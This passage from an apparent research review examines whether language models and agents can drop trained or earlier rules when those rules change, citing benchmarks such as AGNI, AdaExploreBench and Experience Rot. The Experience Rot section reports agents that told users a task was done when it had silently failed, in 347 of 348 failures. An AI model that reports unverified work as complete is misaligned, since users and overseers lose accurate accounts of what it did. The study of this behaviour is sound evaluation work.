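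The scores for the large models fit that explanation, but those for the small ones are odd. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model got the highest score in the table when reading ordinary sentences, but it probably was not the best at following contrary rules. It may have responded to some cue in the wording, as the smallest PaLM model may have done on Redefine. Three of the nine models also did better with sentences than with code. All nine are older open models, and the score comes from the probability of the next token, so none of them could reason in writing before choosing. The probe measures a model's initial leaning, which a current reasoning model might overcome.

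The models then played 45 levels in each of the first two tiers and 50 in the third. Some chose their moves directly, while others wrote code. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Player | Familiar rules | Contrary rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71 | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing a program to solve the level | 13 | 11 | 4 |
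| Qwen2.5-72B, writing a program to solve the level | 62 | 53 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, repeatedly writing and correcting a simulator | 62 | 53 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary fine-tuning | 89 | 60 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after paired training | 93 | 76 | 62 |
| People | 96 | 82 | 78 |

Inverse scaling appeared in the probe but not in play. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 7-billion one in every tier, both when choosing moves and when writing programs. Greater planning skill can outweigh a stronger prior, as greater skill can in MATHEMAGIC's altered calculations.

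The fine-tuned models did not choose moves. They wrote a small Python simulator of the game under the current rules, and an ordinary search program used it to find a solution. Xu and colleagues trained one version on about 600 paired examples, each with a single map and two contradictory rules. With WALL IS STOP, the correct simulator blocks the player at walls, and with WALL IS PASS it doesn't. If v is the map, r₊ and r₋ are the familiar and contrary rules, and c₊ and c₋ are the programs that fit them, training minimizes the average of

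loss = −log P(c₊ | v, r₊) − 2 log P(c₋ | v, r₋).

The 2 gives extra weight to the contrary rule. A model that looked only at the map would write the same program both times and get at least one wrong, so it can reduce the loss only by reading the rule. The training pairs also include cases in which the familiar rule still holds. These guard against learning to override it too often, a danger seen in Yamin and colleagues' small network.

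The gain seems to extend beyond the training maps. The paired model's success rate was 76.4% on familiar layouts, 74.3% on new ones, and 72.4% on new combinations of rules, such as WALL IS MELT. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 48.2% of those new combinations. This is better transfer than O'Brien and colleagues got from training on altered arithmetic, but every new rule here used words and a board format that the model had already practised.

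When rules changed during a level, paired training raised success from 48% to 62%, or from 24 levels to 31. The difference is promising, but it is only seven levels, and it doesn't show that the model gave up an earlier rule. The player makes the changes itself, so it doesn't have to detect them, and the rules in force are always visible on the board. The fine-tuned model writes its simulator from the current board, with no record of previous rules. Keeping earlier rules out of view is a sensible way to build an agent, but it means the test can't show what the model would do with an earlier rule still in its conversation. The models that chose moves directly were at a disadvantage because they had to give the whole sequence at once, without seeing the board after each step.

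### Changes that the agent must notice

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Its system, AGNI, starts with a task that GPT-5.5 has solved and looks for an assumption behind the solution, for example, that a certain folder accepts new files. AGNI breaks that assumption, perhaps by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails and GPT-5.5 can still find another.

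Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' work on altered tasks from the first set. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognized signs of the change about equally often, in 80.0% and 80.6% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Weaker models more often retried something that had already failed. GPT-5.5 labeled its own work as well as that of other models, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

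The experiment also measured what an announcement is worth. Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to deal with it, and calculated

share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ (success on the original − success when not told).

An agent that scores 90% under the original rules, 60% after an unannounced change, and 80% when told about the change has recovered two-thirds of its loss. On the first set of tasks, the models recovered 71.7% of their loss on average, and every model recovered at least 59%. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change. The rest may come from the extra work of getting around the change or from failing to use the information.

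The change was in place from the start of the task, although these agents discovered it as they worked. None of them had used the folder before it became read-only, so their assumption came from training rather than from experience in the task.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) changes a hidden rule while agents are using it. An agent sees each case as a list of numbers and picks one of four actions, from mild to strong. The rule determines which numbers matter and whether each makes the correct action stronger or weaker. The agent can try out invented cases to learn the rule. Partway through, without warning, a different number starts to matter in place of one of the old ones, and the effect of another reverses. Random choices would score 0, and a perfect score is 100.

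Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9, while the average for all eight models was about 37. Keeping the rule fixed raised scores by only 6.2 points on average, so most of the difficulty was in learning a hidden rule, whether or not it changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14.7 points higher when the rule stayed fixed. The weakest models gained less than one point, but they had barely learned the original rule, so they had little to unlearn.

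Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change. On a 100-point measure of how accurately they described the change, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7, GPT-6 Sol 47.6 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 10.0. GPT-6 Sol's performance barely fell when the rule changed, even though it often misdescribed the change, so an agent can apparently adjust its choices without describing the change accurately.

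Psychologists have a much older test of this kind, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without notice. A player who keeps sorting by the old rule makes the equivalent of the 111 error, except that nobody has announced a new rule.

Studies of language models on this test have disagreed. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title, but *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested was much less accurate than people. The models also did not make fewer errors from following the old rule as they had more turns with the new one, whereas people do.

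More recent models do better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) required five correct matches in a row to complete a rule. It scored each completed rule as 5 divided by the number of guesses, so a player who needed eight guesses scored 0.625. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they had a record of their moves, as the models did. The best of the ten models reached the human range. When the cards were pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or returned to one the feedback had already ruled out.

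That measure counts a return to any rejected rule, not just the one in force before the change. A more direct test would tell the model each new rule when it takes effect. The model would then not have to detect the change, so any remaining errors would come from failing to apply the rule.

Some tests change so much at once that the effect of a new rule can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, put agents in a grid world with a limited view, unreliable movement, spreading hazards and conditions that shifted every 25 steps. The four strongest models escaped in 22 to 50% of games. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took only 23 steps on average, so it had often finished before the conditions first shifted.

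### Announcing a change to an agent

Companies often train a policy into a model so that they don't have to repeat it in every prompt. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tested what happens when the prompt overrides that policy. The new prompt might keep the policy's name but alter its conditions, or require a different version of a tool. The paper's proposed training method handled these updates better than the alternatives. As in base-9 arithmetic, the prompt announces a change to a rule the model learned in training, but here the developer trained the old rule into the model deliberately. The new policy is in the prompt from the start of the conversation, so the agent has not been acting on the old one.

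The closest experiment to an announced mid-task change is in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with similar names. The paper gave agents two similar tasks in a row and changed one detail of a tool in between. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", which the service then renames "guests". If the agent uses the old name for the next meeting, the service returns no error and stores a meeting with no participants.

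Agents could always find the service's current documentation with one search. Agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded in 88 to 100% of cases when that documentation was complete. Agents that had first done a task under the old version succeeded in only 26 to 49%. Even when the tool description sent with each new request listed the new field, the success rate was only 49%. In 347 of 348 failures, the agent told the user that the job was done.

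Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of helping the experienced agents, with these results:

| Addition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| A notice that the service had changed, plus a version number | 50 |
| Documentation in the system prompt or tool description | 54–55 |
| Documentation in the user's request | 99 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation | 29 |
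| Instruction in the user's request to check the documentation | 99 |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91 |

The update notice gave a date and pointed to the documentation but didn't describe the change. In the test with three answers, the equivalent would be "The base has changed; see the manual." An explicit instruction to use base 9 is more like putting the documentation in the request, which almost eliminated the failures. An agent can evidently drop a rule it has just been using if the request includes the new one. This is encouraging, but the new rule was as simple as a field name, and the agent had to apply it only once.

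Where the rule appeared mattered more than whether it appeared. When the system prompt told agents to check the documentation, 98% did so in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one, after they had used the tool successfully. More practice reduced success from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's description and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." This resembles the unpropagated refutation that Co and Konuganti found in atomic chess, but here the agent's own earlier success had created the habit.

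Part of the experiment tested whether an earlier rule would override a default from training. Some versions of the calendar numbered the months from 1, the usual way, and others from 0, as some programming languages do. The documentation gave the range of months but not the starting number. Agents without an earlier task always succeeded when January was 1 but only 40% of the time when it was 0, so they clearly defaulted to 1. When an earlier request had explained one numbering and the service then switched to the other, every agent used the earlier numbering on its first attempt. Even agents that had learned to call January 0 did this when the service switched to the usual numbering, so on the first attempt a rule from a few messages before overrode the default from training.

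No one had told these agents about the new numbering, so they were not disobeying an instruction. But they could have checked the stored event, which showed how the service had interpreted their input. When Xu and colleagues told them to check it, their success rate with incomplete documentation rose from 23% to 69%, though they needed more than three times as many model calls as an agent with up-to-date experience.

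### Reasoning from fixed rules to changing ones

People who worry about agents on the strength of fixed-rule tests are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Models sometimes fall back on a trained default even when they have understood a stated rule.
2. An agent whose rules change must also set aside an old rule.
3. A model that has trouble setting aside a trained default will also have trouble with a rule from earlier in the task.
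4. The feedback and tools that agents have don't reliably correct the resulting errors.

If these are true, some agents will go on applying old rules after a change, and a fixed-rule test can help to identify them.

There is good evidence that models fall back on trained defaults, but how often they do so varies widely by model and task. GPT-4o solved every problem in one small experiment with unfamiliar number bases, while much newer models blundered in atomic chess. A rule change by definition requires an agent to set aside the old rule, unless the agent rebuilds its plan from the current rules alone, as in *Baba Is You*.

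The step from trained defaults to recent rules is the weakest part of the argument. A default such as base 10 comes from a huge number of training examples, while an earlier rule may appear in only a few lines of text. But those lines are in the model's context, and they may include a record of the model applying the rule successfully. The month-numbering results show that a recent rule can override a default, so a model that resists one won't necessarily resist the other. Researchers could test this by giving several models the base-8-then-base-9 task and checking whether those that most often answer 89 in a fresh conversation also most often answer 111 after a switch. If the two tendencies are unrelated, a fixed-rule test can't identify the agents most likely to keep following an earlier rule.

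The main objection to the argument concerns the last premise. A model taking a fixed-rule test usually gets one attempt and no tools. An agent can see the results of its actions, run code and reread the rule, so it might need only one step to correct a mistake that would ruin a test answer.

Feedback helps when the agent looks for it. In *Experience Rot*, agents that used an outdated field and then checked the stored result corrected the error in 94 of 97 cases. But they often didn't check, and the service gave no sign that anything was wrong. Singh and colleagues' agents usually got some sign of a problem, but the weaker ones often failed to find the cause. Feedback is more useful when an outdated action produces an obvious error than when it appears to succeed.

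Running code removes many of the errors that a fixed-rule test detects, as it did for GPT-4 with shuffled alphabets. But Python applies whatever rule the agent gives it. If the agent's code still adds 27 and 62 in base 8 after the user has switched to base 9, it will return 111. Saved programs can also preserve an old rule. When the agents in *Experience Rot* kept a reusable script with notes for later tasks, 92% of the notes recorded the outdated field or value.

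Rereading is the simplest remedy, and putting the rule in the user's latest message worked almost every time. But unprompted, no more than 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not it had changed. Having the rule in view is also not always enough, as the atomic chess results show. The objection therefore shows that agents can recover from errors that a fixed-rule test would count as final, but how often they do depends on whether their developers make them check.

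Progress in learning new rules is another reason not to treat these failures as permanent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an agent must work out unfamiliar rules by acting. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. Current agents can clearly learn rules without being told them. But giving up a rule that has been working is a different problem, and a high score on new puzzles doesn't show how an agent would handle it.

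A fixed-rule test is more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that reverts to base 10 when the prompt asks for base 9 from the start is poorly suited to work with unusual conventions, unless it can check its results. Passing the test shows that a model can follow an announced rule that conflicts with a habit from training. The model could still keep calculating in base 8 after a switch to another base, or fail to detect that the base had changed.
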